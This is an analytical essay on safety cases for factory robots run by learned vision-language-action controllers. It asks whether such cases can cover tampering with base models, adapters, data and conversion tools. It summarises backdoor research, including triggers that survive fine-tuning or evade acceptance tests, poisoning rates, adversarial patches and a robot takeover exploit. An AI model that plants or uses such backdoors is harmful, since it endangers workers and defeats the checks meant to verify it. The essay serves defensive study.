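# Can safety cases for learned robot controllers account for supply chain tampering?

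## Safety cases, functional safety and learned robot controllers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Companies in rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, defence and the car industry now write safety cases.

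Engineers developed safety cases for machines whose behaviour somebody had designed and written down. Some robots now run a learned controller, which is a control policy produced by training on data. The robot's builder often adapts it from a model somebody else published. Supply chain tampering is the deliberate alteration of such a model, or of the data and tools used to make it, before it reaches the robot. A safety case for the robot rests on several premises about the model, and tampering can make some of them false without the people who wrote the case noticing.

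### Claim, argument and evidence

In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is an assertion that the case's author wants others to accept, usually about a property of the system. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, design documents, field experience or source code analysis. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Top-level claims tend to be too vague to support directly with evidence, so the author splits them into subclaims until evidence can support the lowest ones directly. A claim that the author asserts without support is an assumption.

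Hawkins uses an insulin pump as a small example. The top claim is that the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use, and three notes define the terms. "Infusion pump" is the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" is use according to the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to go through the hazard log one entry at a time, which yields three subclaims: the design adequately addresses the risk of low blood sugar, of high blood sugar and of infection. To support the first, an engineer might add the subclaim that the pump never exceeds its set dose and cite bench tests as evidence, though these support the subclaim only if the tested pump is the same as the pump that ships.

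Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms hold the reasoning ("strategies") and circles point to evidence ("solutions"), with further symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The other well-known notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has the same three main parts, which give it its name. Neither notation makes an argument sound, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for GSN, states explicitly that drawing an argument does not establish its truth. Under the standard's rules, an assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it. An assumption near the top of the diagram that nobody has interfered with the software would therefore apply to most of the argument.

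Hawkins notes that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable but a new fact can still defeat it. Safety cases can also be poorly made. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that its safety case was riddled with errors and essentially a paperwork exercise. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, since the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support.

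Part of Hawkins's remedy is to separate the risk argument from the confidence argument. The risk argument shows that the design controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the risk argument, including the integrity of the processes and tools that produced its evidence. Tampering is mostly a problem for the confidence argument, because a hazard analysis can be flawless even when the test results supporting it come from a doctored model.

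### Functional safety and its levels

Much of the evidence in a machine's safety case concerns functional safety. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013) defines this as the part of overall safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs. The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a temperature sensor in the windings of an electric motor that triggers a switch to cut the power before the motor can overheat. The motor loses this protection if either the sensor or the switch fails.

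IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times, as when a relay wears out. Systematic failures have a deterministic cause, such as a design mistake or a programming error, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process or procedures removes them. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, explain that a systematic failure requires both an existing mistake and a condition that triggers it. The failure recurs whenever the condition does. A system that shows no systematic failures under some conditions may still have them under others. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, closely fits this description, except that someone deliberately inserted the fault and chose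 its trigger.

Engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, according to the standard's note reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*. They can't do the same for systematic failures, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to foresee.

The standard grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with a band of permitted failure rates for each. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* explains that at SIL 2, a function that acts only rarely must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed. A function in frequent or constant use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 years, counting a year as roughly 10,000 hours. Machine builders also use a parallel scale, the performance levels (PL) a to e of the standard ISO 13849-1. Keyence's *PL (Performance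 Level)* lists the bands for this scale. The hourly figures for the two scales correspond as follows.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL | Failures per demand at that SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
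| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

These numbers mainly cover hardware, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out. For software, a SIL requires the developer to use suitable techniques for specification, programming and testing, on the theory that careful work leaves few mistakes. None of the bands includes a probability that somebody deliberately altered the software.

### Safety and security

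Security engineers, rather than safety engineers, have traditionally dealt with deliberate tampering. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from its environment. If an outsider swaps the file that controls a robot arm, that is a security failure, and it can lead to a safety failure, such as the arm crushing someone's hand. The two fields nevertheless developed separate regulations, standards and engineering cultures. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security, and they think supply chain integrity is among the areas that need more scrutiny.

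### How a vision-language-action model is built and delivered

The main example of a learned controller is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that modern versions share. A visual encoder converts each camera image into numerical features. A language model combines those features with the instruction and, in some systems, with the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands such as joint torques or gripper velocities. The controller is a conditional probability distribution, π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of each possible next action *a*, given the observations so far *o* and the instruction *l*. Many models produce a chunk of several actions at once, and the robot carries out the whole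 chunk before the model processes a new image.

The encoder and the language model are first trained on images and text from the internet, and robot developers usually take both ready-made. Developers then fine-tune the combination on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often with a person steering it. The usual training objective is to make the demonstrated action at each step as probable as possible, whether the demonstration is sound or malicious.

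Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, pools about a million of them from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. OpenVLA, an openly available model with seven billion weights, builds on an existing language model and visual encoder and was trained on 970,000 of those demonstrations. Most published research on attacking and defending models of this kind uses OpenVLA as its target.

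Users can adapt a large pre-trained model of this sort, called a base model, to their own robot and task. Retraining billions of weights costs too much for most users, so the standard method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and learns a small correction. Where the base model multiplies by a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model multiplies by *W* + *BA*, with *B* tall and thin and *A* short and wide. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* and *A* of rank 16 hold about 131,000 between them, less than one percent as many. The file containing these corrections, called the adapter, is small and easy to share but useless alone. The robot's behaviour comes from the base model and adapter combined, so examining the base model, however thoroughly, is not enough to assess the controller.

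The next step, conversion, gets less attention. To run the model on the robot's computer, an engineer will often merge the adapter into the base weights, round the weights to fewer bits so they fit in memory, and translate the result into the format the chip needs. The file on the robot then matches neither of the original downloads byte for byte, even when everyone has acted honestly. Installation is the last step, and software updates may repeat it many times over the robot's life.

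Learned components are difficult for safety engineers even when no attacker is involved. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes this to the training data, which act as the component's specification but are always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Formal proof methods also do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

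### A factory arm beside people

For example, a factory arm might lift metal castings from a bin and set them in a fixture at a bench where a worker inspects the finished parts. The arm runs an open-weight base model, one whose weights anyone can download, from a public model-sharing hub. A third-party adapter specializes the model for handling castings. A company called an integrator has combined the arm, gripper, software and guarding into a working installation for the factory's owner.

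| Piece | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Base model | A research group or company, through the public hub |
| Data behind the base model | The web, and many robotics laboratories |
| Adapter and its demonstrations | A third-party developer, through the hub |
| Conversion | The integrator, with other people's software tools |
| Installation and acceptance tests | The integrator, at the factory |
| Arm and its safety controller | The robot manufacturer |
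| Safety-rated scanner | A maker of safety components |

A safety-rated laser scanner monitors the floor around the bench, in place of a fence between the arm and the worker. When somebody enters the outer zone, the safety controller slows the arm, and when they come closer, it stops the arm before contact is possible. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace safety regulator, calls this speed and separation monitoring. It says that wherever safety depends on a speed limit, a safety function should check that the robot does not exceed it. In this example, the scanner and the safety controller receive no commands from the learned model.

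The manual predates the current robot standards, but they use the same method. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robot installations, gives the protective stop a default rating of PL d or SIL 2. By the table above, either rating means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A designer may choose another level but must justify it with a fuller risk assessment.

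OSHA expects the integrator to make sure someone completes a risk assessment before the arm goes into service, and the employer to keep the installation compliant afterwards. It recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from data, as one quick check for changes to the safety settings since the last inspection. For this arm, those settings would include the scanner's zones and the speed limits. The learned model's weights are in a separate file, so a checksum of the safety settings would not reveal a change to them.

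### The argument under test

Suppose the integrator writes a safety case for this arm. The top claim is that the arm is acceptably safe for moving castings at this bench with a worker beside it. One argument for this claim relies on the learned controller and needs all of the first three premises below to be true. The fourth premise belongs to a separate argument that does not depend on trusting the controller. If the fourth premise held for every hazard at the bench, the safety case could still support the top claim even if the other three failed.

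1. **Tests show how the model behaves in use.** The integrator has watched the arm complete many picks, with people moving about nearby, and infers that it will behave the same way on an ordinary shift.
2. **The development evidence is honest.** The records of what went into the base model and the adapter, and of how each performed, are true. The integrator produced few of them and takes most on trust from developers it may never have met.
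3. **The installed model is the assessed one.** Whatever happened during download, merging, conversion and updating, the weights now running on the arm behave as the tested weights did.
4. **If the model is hostile, something independent still prevents harm.** Even with a controller that is trying to injure the worker, the scanner, the safety controller and the limits they enforce are enough.

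## What supply chain tampering with a robot model is

The integrator in the factory example downloads a base model, an adapter and several software tools, and somebody could have deliberately altered any of them. A person tampers with a robot's supply chain if they deliberately give a model, adapter, dataset or tool a property that affects the robot's behaviour, hide that property from the people who will rely on the result, and do both before anyone installs the affected version on the robot.

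The definition doesn't require an intent to injure. It covers sabotaging the arm so that the factory loses a contract, which still puts the worker at the bench at risk. It also covers changes that don't involve a backdoor, such as altering an adapter so that the arm always grips badly, though the integrator would probably reject that adapter during acceptance tests. Researchers have concentrated on backdoors because a model that works normally until its trigger appears can pass those tests.

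### Defects, misleading inputs and takeovers

An honest developer can accidentally produce a fault that looks just like a backdoor. If the operator in the adapter's demonstrations happened to work faster whenever a blue crate stood nearby, the arm may speed up near blue crates. This accident and a backdoor are both systematic failures, but a tester is more likely to come across the accident. If blue crates are common in the factory, the integrator has a fair chance of seeing the fault in a trial run. An attacker can choose an object that testers are unlikely to bring, and have somebody carry it in later.

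An attacker can also mislead a model without altering it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to disrupt the model's output when the camera sees it. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several such attacks alongside backdoors. Without any change to the weights, one patch made OpenVLA fail every simulated task, and a printed version made a real arm crash into a rubbish can. A backdoor also depends on what the camera sees, so its trigger might look like a patch to someone on the factory floor. Replacing the model with one whose data and training had not been tampered with would remove a backdoor but leave the robot about as vulnerable to patches as before. The survey by Li and colleagues makes the same distinction between attacks on training and attacks during use.

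Taking over a robot in operation is another distinct kind of attack. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes two ways to gain full control of the computer that runs the movements of the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) summarises the route that starts over Bluetooth. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from nearby devices without pairing. Unitree's cloud service then released the robot's key material to any valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi set-up software, where a memory error let him run his own commands.

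INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cyber security agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before the write-up came out. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), firmware released on 1 September reportedly blocks the whole chain, though Laflamme has not checked this. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier flaw of this kind, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It affected two of Unitree's four-legged robots and two humanoids.

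None of this required an altered model, and every G1 could have left the factory with unaltered weights. But someone with full control of a robot's computer can overwrite the files on it, including a learned model. The premise that the installed model is the assessed one would then be false, and a check at delivery would not have caught the change. If the attacker instead broke into the manufacturer's update server and robots automatically downloaded altered weights from it, that would be supply chain tampering, because the weights would have been altered before they were installed.

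### Hard cases

An adapter author who trains on badly recorded demonstrations without checking them has been careless but has not tampered. If whoever supplied one of the demonstrations altered it on purpose, that is tampering, and the author is a victim of it like everyone downstream. The integrator can't tell these situations apart by looking at the adapter. A safety case has to cover both, with different evidence for each. Reviewing the author's working methods is a reasonable way to guard against carelessness, but a weak defense against a recording designed to pass review.

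Undisclosed behaviour that comes from the vendor is harder to classify. Suppose the adapter's developer makes the arm slow down when a licence lapses and leaves this out of the documentation. No outsider has changed the file, which is exactly what the developer meant to ship. The definition above still covers this case, because it is based on whether the model matches what the developer told the integrator, not whether it matches an earlier clean version. Including the case seems better for a safety case, though some people would prefer to call it a dishonest product, because the integrator's claims about the arm are just as false and a digital signature tracing the file to the developer would still be genuine. If the developer had documented the slowdown, the integrator could assess it like any other feature.

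Tampering can also occur when someone contributes altered demonstrations to a public collection, which a base-model developer then uses in good faith. The contributor may not know which robots will end up with the backdoor. Everyone after them keeps truthful records, yet the backdoor still gets through, so honest suppliers are not enough. A researcher who publishes a backdoored model with a clear label is not tampering, because the backdoor is disclosed, but someone who uploads a copy without the label is hiding it.

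### Points of entry

| Point of entry | Who could alter it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Anyone who contributes recordings or runs the collection | A curator who watches the recordings |
| Base model | The developer's staff, or a company they pay to train it | Other users of the model, if one of them meets the trigger |
| Adapter | Its author, or whoever supplied the demonstrations | Perhaps only the integrator |
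| File format and loader | Whoever uploads the file or maintains the loading software | The hub's malware scanner |
| Conversion | Maintainers of the conversion tools, or the integrator's own staff | An engineer who compares the model's outputs before and after |
| Distribution | Anyone who controls the hub account, a mirror site or the update server | Anyone who compares the file's checksum with the original's |

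An attacker who can only contribute data doesn't need to contribute much. In most of their backdoor experiments, Li, Zhao and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations, which would be 20 recordings for an adapter built from 500. A curator who watched one of those recordings would see the arm doing the wrong task, but other methods are harder to spot. Li and colleagues' survey describes one, State Backdoor, in which the trigger is the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task, so nothing in the scene has to look unusual. Another, Clean-Action, uses tiny errors and pauses that each look harmless but together ruin the task.

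Whoever trains the base model has much more freedom, and that may not be the company whose name is on it. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes a customer who pays an outside provider for the expensive training and cannot see how it is done. The owner of rented computers used for training may have similar freedom.

Adapters probably get the least scrutiny. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which concerns language models, notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters and that users often merge and deploy one after only a quick sanity check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that adapters have no institutional review and that their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. A hub can delete an adapter after a complaint, but *Unreal Thinking* (2026) says that copies can keep circulating through mirrors and direct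 sharing. An adapter for handling castings may have only a handful of users who could complain. Once the integrator merges it into the base weights, the robot no longer holds a separate adapter file to examine.

Some common file formats for saving models can hold program code as well as numbers, so an attacker can add malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, but they don't prevent backdoors, which are stored in the numbers themselves.

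Converting a model changes its file even when no one has tampered with it, so a mismatch between the converted file and the download would not reveal whether a malicious conversion tool had made an extra change. Distribution is the easiest point to defend, provided the integrator gets the original file's checksum from a source the attacker does not control.

A robot can have other learned parts besides the controller. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists targets of supply chain attacks including image-processing models and add-on packages for ROS, a widely used set of robot software. One attack it describes, TrojanRobot, inserts a malicious vision model between the part that plans the task and the part that perceives the scene.

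### Backdoors in robot models

*BadVLA* put backdoors into versions of OpenVLA and tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The trigger was a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick. The arm completed at least 93% of its tasks without the trigger and almost none with it. The average attack success rate was between 96% and 98% for each trigger.

But users of a base model usually train it further on their own data, which might erase the backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its attack survives such fine-tuning, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that the attack's average score was only 31.7% after fine-tuning on clean data. They were presenting a rival attack, so they had some incentive to show BadVLA performing poorly, but the drop is large.

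Zhou and colleagues' own attack, INFUSE, exploits the fact that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model much less than others. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions. They put the backdoor only in the more stable parts, with a blue mug as a typical trigger. To simulate an innocent user, they then fine-tuned the altered model on clean demonstrations. In this design, the attacker never touches the user's data or the finished controller. The table gives averages after this fine-tuning.

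| Model and setting | Normal model's task success | INFUSE model's task success, no trigger | INFUSE attack success rate | BadVLA attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulation | 42.7% | 40.8% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

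Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on where it is placed in the model. When Zhou and colleagues spread the backdoor across all of OpenVLA-7B, the score after fine-tuning was 42.2%, and when they put it only in the parts that change most, it was 10.8%. An integrator who trains a downloaded model further may well remove a backdoor by luck, but shouldn't count on this if the attacker planned for further training. Low-rank adaptation leaves the base weights in place, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to remove backdoors more reliably.

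### What the success rates measure

*BadVLA* and INFUSE use the same formula. *T* is the rate at which a model completes its tasks with the trigger in view, and *C* is the rate without it. The subscript *a* marks the altered model, and *n* marks a normal one.

Attack success rate = min(1, (1 − *T*ₐ/*T*ₙ) × (*C*ₐ/*C*ₙ))

The first factor is the share of normal performance that disappears when the trigger is present. The second lowers the score if the altered model is noticeably worse without the trigger, since users would then be suspicious. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the altered OpenVLA-7B completed 2.0% of tasks with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The normal model completed 96.2% with the trigger and 96.9% without it. The score is (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or about 96.6%. Cruder attacks that *BadVLA* included for comparison scored zero because they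 left the arm unable to do any task, with or without the trigger.

This formula measures lost task success, not injury. An arm that freezes when it sees the mug gets the same score as one that swings at the worker, though freezing is close to the safest thing the factory arm could do. The score also doesn't depend on whether the arm made the motion the attacker wanted. Zhou and colleagues found that the task still failed after clean fine-tuning had partly corrected the altered arm's path.

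The figures for real robots need extra care because the normal model on the Franka arm picked up an object and put it in a box in only 18% of attempts. The trigger cut the altered model's rate from 18% to 2%, which counts as an attack success rate of 88.9%. The effect looks real, but the controller was poor even without tampering, and no integrator would have put it beside a worker.

*AttackVLA* uses three other definitions of success rate. For attacks meant to disrupt a task, it is the share of tasks that fail. For attacks meant to immobilise the robot, it is the share of trials in which the arm stays still. For attacks with a chosen goal, it is the share of trials in which the robot carries out the attacker's sequence of actions. The task failure rate can greatly overstate an attack's effect. The printed patch had a 42.5% success rate on the real arm, but a backdoored version of the same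 model failed 40% of its tasks with no trigger present, so much of that 42.5% could be ordinary failure.

Action sequences chosen by the attacker matter more for the safety case and are harder to produce. Li, Zhao and colleagues built a backdoor called BackdoorVLA that makes the robot carry out a complete task of the attacker's choosing. Its trigger combined an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. Across three models in simulation, it succeeded in 58.4% of trials on average. Success rates ranged from 100% on one group of LIBERO tasks to 19.2% on another, both with OpenVLA. On a real Franka arm, the altered model carried out the attacker's task, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate instead of in the bin, in 50% of trials.

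The phrase alone worked better than the object alone, at 66.7% against 46.2%. This is mildly reassuring for the factory arm, which gets the same instruction all day, because an attacker would need a way to change that instruction to use the phrase. The object would only have to be on the bench.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attacker also chooses what the robot should do, which is to pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate. The attacker alters only 1% of the demonstrations but controls the training as well as the data. The paper reports completion of the attacker's task separately from failure of the original task, which is better practice than reporting a single combined score.

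None of these scores measures collisions or contact forces, so they can't be converted into a probability of injury. An imprecise attack can still be dangerous, as the collision with the rubbish can showed. *AttackVLA* also tested an older backdoor, TabVLA, that makes the gripper open on cue. The backdoor worked in at least 88% of simulated trials but only 20% of trials on the real arm. At the factory bench, opening the gripper would drop a casting, possibly onto someone's foot.

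Most of these experiments altered a whole model, and there is less direct evidence about tampered robot adapters. For controllers that turn images into motion, the closest example is BackdoorVLA, which Li, Zhao and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation, so the backdoor fits into the same sort of small correction that an adapter file contains. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) studies a tampered adapter that an integrator loads unknowingly, but that adapter is for a language model that writes commands for a robot.

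### Cases outside the laboratory

In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models containing harmful code on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. One of them opened a connection that could give an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. That attack targeted the computer rather than a robot's behaviour, but an intruder on the integrator's workstation could then alter the weights or the test results stored on it.

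Attackers have also compromised ordinary software tools. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor that a trusted maintainer had hidden in xz, compression software found on most Linux systems. He found it because his remote logins had become about half a second slower. The tools that convert a robot's model depend on many similar packages.

Public records on robots themselves mainly describe ways to take them over. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which is linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of the 255 entries specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 over a network without logging in, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The database lists weaknesses rather than attacks, so it can't show how often anyone has altered a robot's weights.

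Researchers built all the robot backdoors described above for their own experiments. Real cases would be hard to count even with full access to accident reports, because a backdoor causes no accident until its trigger appears, and the resulting failure may look like an ordinary failed grasp. The normal model on Zhou and colleagues' Franka arm failed about 70% of the time, so one more failure next to a blue mug would have been hard to notice.

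## Whether tests and inspection can rule out a hidden behaviour

The integrator's most direct evidence about the factory arm is how it behaves in acceptance tests. The first premise of the safety case is that the arm will behave the same way on an ordinary shift. A run of clean tests puts a bound on the failure rate, which is often reasonable for accidental faults but provides very little evidence about a fault whose trigger somebody else chose.

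### What clean tests support

If each pick independently has a probability *f* of failing dangerously, the probability that the arm makes *n* picks without a dangerous failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *f* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* picks without a dangerous failure, the integrator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 picks, this bound is 0.1%.

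Even a 0.1% chance of dangerous failure per pick is high, because an arm making one pick a minute would then fail dangerously about every 17 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour, the upper limit for PL d, takes about three million failure-free hours. One arm running day and night would need more than 340 years, and a hundred arms would need almost three and a half. So even with no attacker, testing alone can't realistically show that a learned controller is as reliable as the standards expect a protective stop to be.

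### The tests have to resemble use

The bound also assumes that the test picks are a fair sample of later picks. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds its method for image classifiers around this condition. It describes the pattern of use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs the software will meet. The method estimates how often the model errs in the neighbourhood of different inputs and weights each estimate by how likely those inputs are in use, so an input that almost never occurs barely affects the result. This is sensible for accidental faults, since a blue crate that never enters the factory can't cause an accident there.

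An attacker can change the profile after the tests. If *t* is the share of picks with the trigger present, and *s* is the probability that the backdoor then causes a dangerous motion, the backdoor causes a dangerous failure in a fraction *t* × *s* of picks. During the tests *t* may well be zero, in which case 3,000 clean picks are compatible with any value of *s*, including 100%. During use, *t* depends on how often the attacker can make the trigger appear.

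Testers might still encounter the trigger by chance. The probability that *n* picks expose the backdoor is 1 − (1 − *ts*)ⁿ, where *t* is the fraction of picks that include the trigger and *s* is the fraction of those in which the backdoor works. If the trigger is an object that appears in one pick in 10,000 and the backdoor always works, 3,000 picks have about a 26% chance of exposing it. If the backdoor works only half the time, as BackdoorVLA did on a real arm, the chance is about 14%.

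Attackers can make a backdoor much less likely to activate by chance during testing by requiring several cues at once. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built a backdoor that needs an offset in the robot's joint readings, a checkerboard pattern in the camera image and a code word in the instruction. They included partial combinations in the training data, paired with normal actions, so that the model would learn to ignore them. If each cue independently appeared in one pick in 100, all three would appear together in one pick in a million, and 3,000 picks would have a 0.3% chance of including that combination.

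Testers can also look for triggers by putting odd objects on the bench. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find as many faults as possible, as such a search does, from testing to estimate reliability. The search is worth doing, but the integrator can't add those picks to the ordinary ones and claim a lower failure rate for an ordinary shift. Restricting the inputs may help more. If the factory arm always receives one fixed instruction that nobody can change, the integrator can test that exact instruction and stop worrying about code words. The camera's input can't be fixed in the same way, because the camera has to see whatever is on the bench.

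### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Let *p* be the probability, before any tests, that somebody has tampered with the model. Let *d* be the probability that the tests would expose the tampering if it were there. If an untampered model always passes, the probability of tampering after clean tests is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the probability that the model is altered and passes, and the denominator is the probability that it passes, altered or not. The results below use an illustrative *p* of 1%.

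| Probability that the tests expose tampering (*d*) | Probability of tampering after clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 0.74% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% |
| 0.9 | 0.10% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% |

The number of tests affects the probability only through *d*. Going from 3,000 picks to three million leaves it at 1% if none of the picks includes the trigger. Both inputs to the formula are hard to estimate. Nobody has a good figure for how often people tamper with robot models, and *d* depends on the attacker's choices as much as the tester's. An integrator who relies on clean tests still has to argue that *d* is high.

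Even the 0.5% in the middle row is high by the standards of functional safety. Assuming that every appearance of the trigger causes a dangerous motion, the average across many such arms stays within one dangerous failure per million hours only if the trigger appears no more than once every 5,000 hours. The attacker has more control over how often the trigger appears than the integrator does.

A second check helps if it catches tampering that the first misses. Two independent checks that each catch half of all tampering would together catch three-quarters. But an attacker who has studied both can design tampering that passes both, and the second check would then add little.

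### What cryptography proves

Theoretical work gives reason to doubt that enough testing will always expose a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it kept back, but the company may know how to alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

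Their most general construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check a signature. The attacker adds a mechanism to the model that treats part of each input as a message and checks whether the rest is a valid signature for it. The check fails on practically every input, and the model produces its usual output. If the signature is valid, the mechanism replaces the output with one the attacker wants.

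The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if the tester has all the weights. An expert who examined the weights might still be able to tell that the model had been altered by recognising the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide.

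Camera noise might corrupt a signature carried by a physical object, although error-correcting codes can make the backdoor less brittle. A typed instruction would carry the signature exactly.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two kinds of simple network, that even someone with the complete weights and training data can't distinguish the altered network from a clean one. Both kinds have a single hidden layer that starts as random numbers. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, replacing them with others that look random but contain a secret pattern. For one kind, random Fourier feature networks, finding the pattern would be as hard as solving certain high-dimensional lattice problems that some modern encryption relies on. For the other, random ReLU networks, it would mean solving the planted clique problem,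 which involves finding a hidden, fully connected group of points in a large random graph.

This stronger proof does not cover vision-language-action models. These models have many layers, and developers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden patterns can survive that process. They also suspect that backdoors planted by altering training data, as in many of the robot experiments, would not meet their definition of undetectable.

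*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule for what counts as a trigger. The model had to learn that rule from the examples, so the defender can recover it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot implant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, attackers and defenders both succeeded on an easy secret rule, and neither did better than chance on a cryptographically hard one.

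This is of little use to the integrator before an attack, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and the integrator has none. Kaneko's result is also about recovering the rule, rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, which the company that trains a base model can do.

### Methods for inspecting a model

Several methods look for signs of a backdoor more directly than acceptance tests do.

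| Method | What it looks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scanning | Unusual patterns in the weights themselves | Adapting a model honestly also changes its weights |
| Trigger reconstruction | A change to the input that reliably causes odd behaviour | The search gets harder as triggers get more complex |
| Activation analysis | Unusual internal signals while the model processes an input | The signs may appear only with the trigger present |
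| Anomaly detection on actions | Motions unlike the robot's normal ones | The robot has to meet the trigger first |

Kaneko found that trigger rules of up to moderate complexity could be recovered from the output of an existing trigger reconstruction method for language models, but more complex rules required more samples. Zhou and colleagues found that their altered robot model still paid strong attention to the trigger after clean fine-tuning. An inspector analysing activations could use that attention as a clue, but only with the trigger in view.

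Syeda and Elmahallawy compared several backdoors in SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, using recorded data from a low-cost arm. They altered 20% of the demonstrations for their own attacks. Their detectors for anomalous robot actions included an Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm for finding outliers, which compared the model's predicted actions on triggered inputs with those on clean inputs. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that the Isolation Forest flagged.

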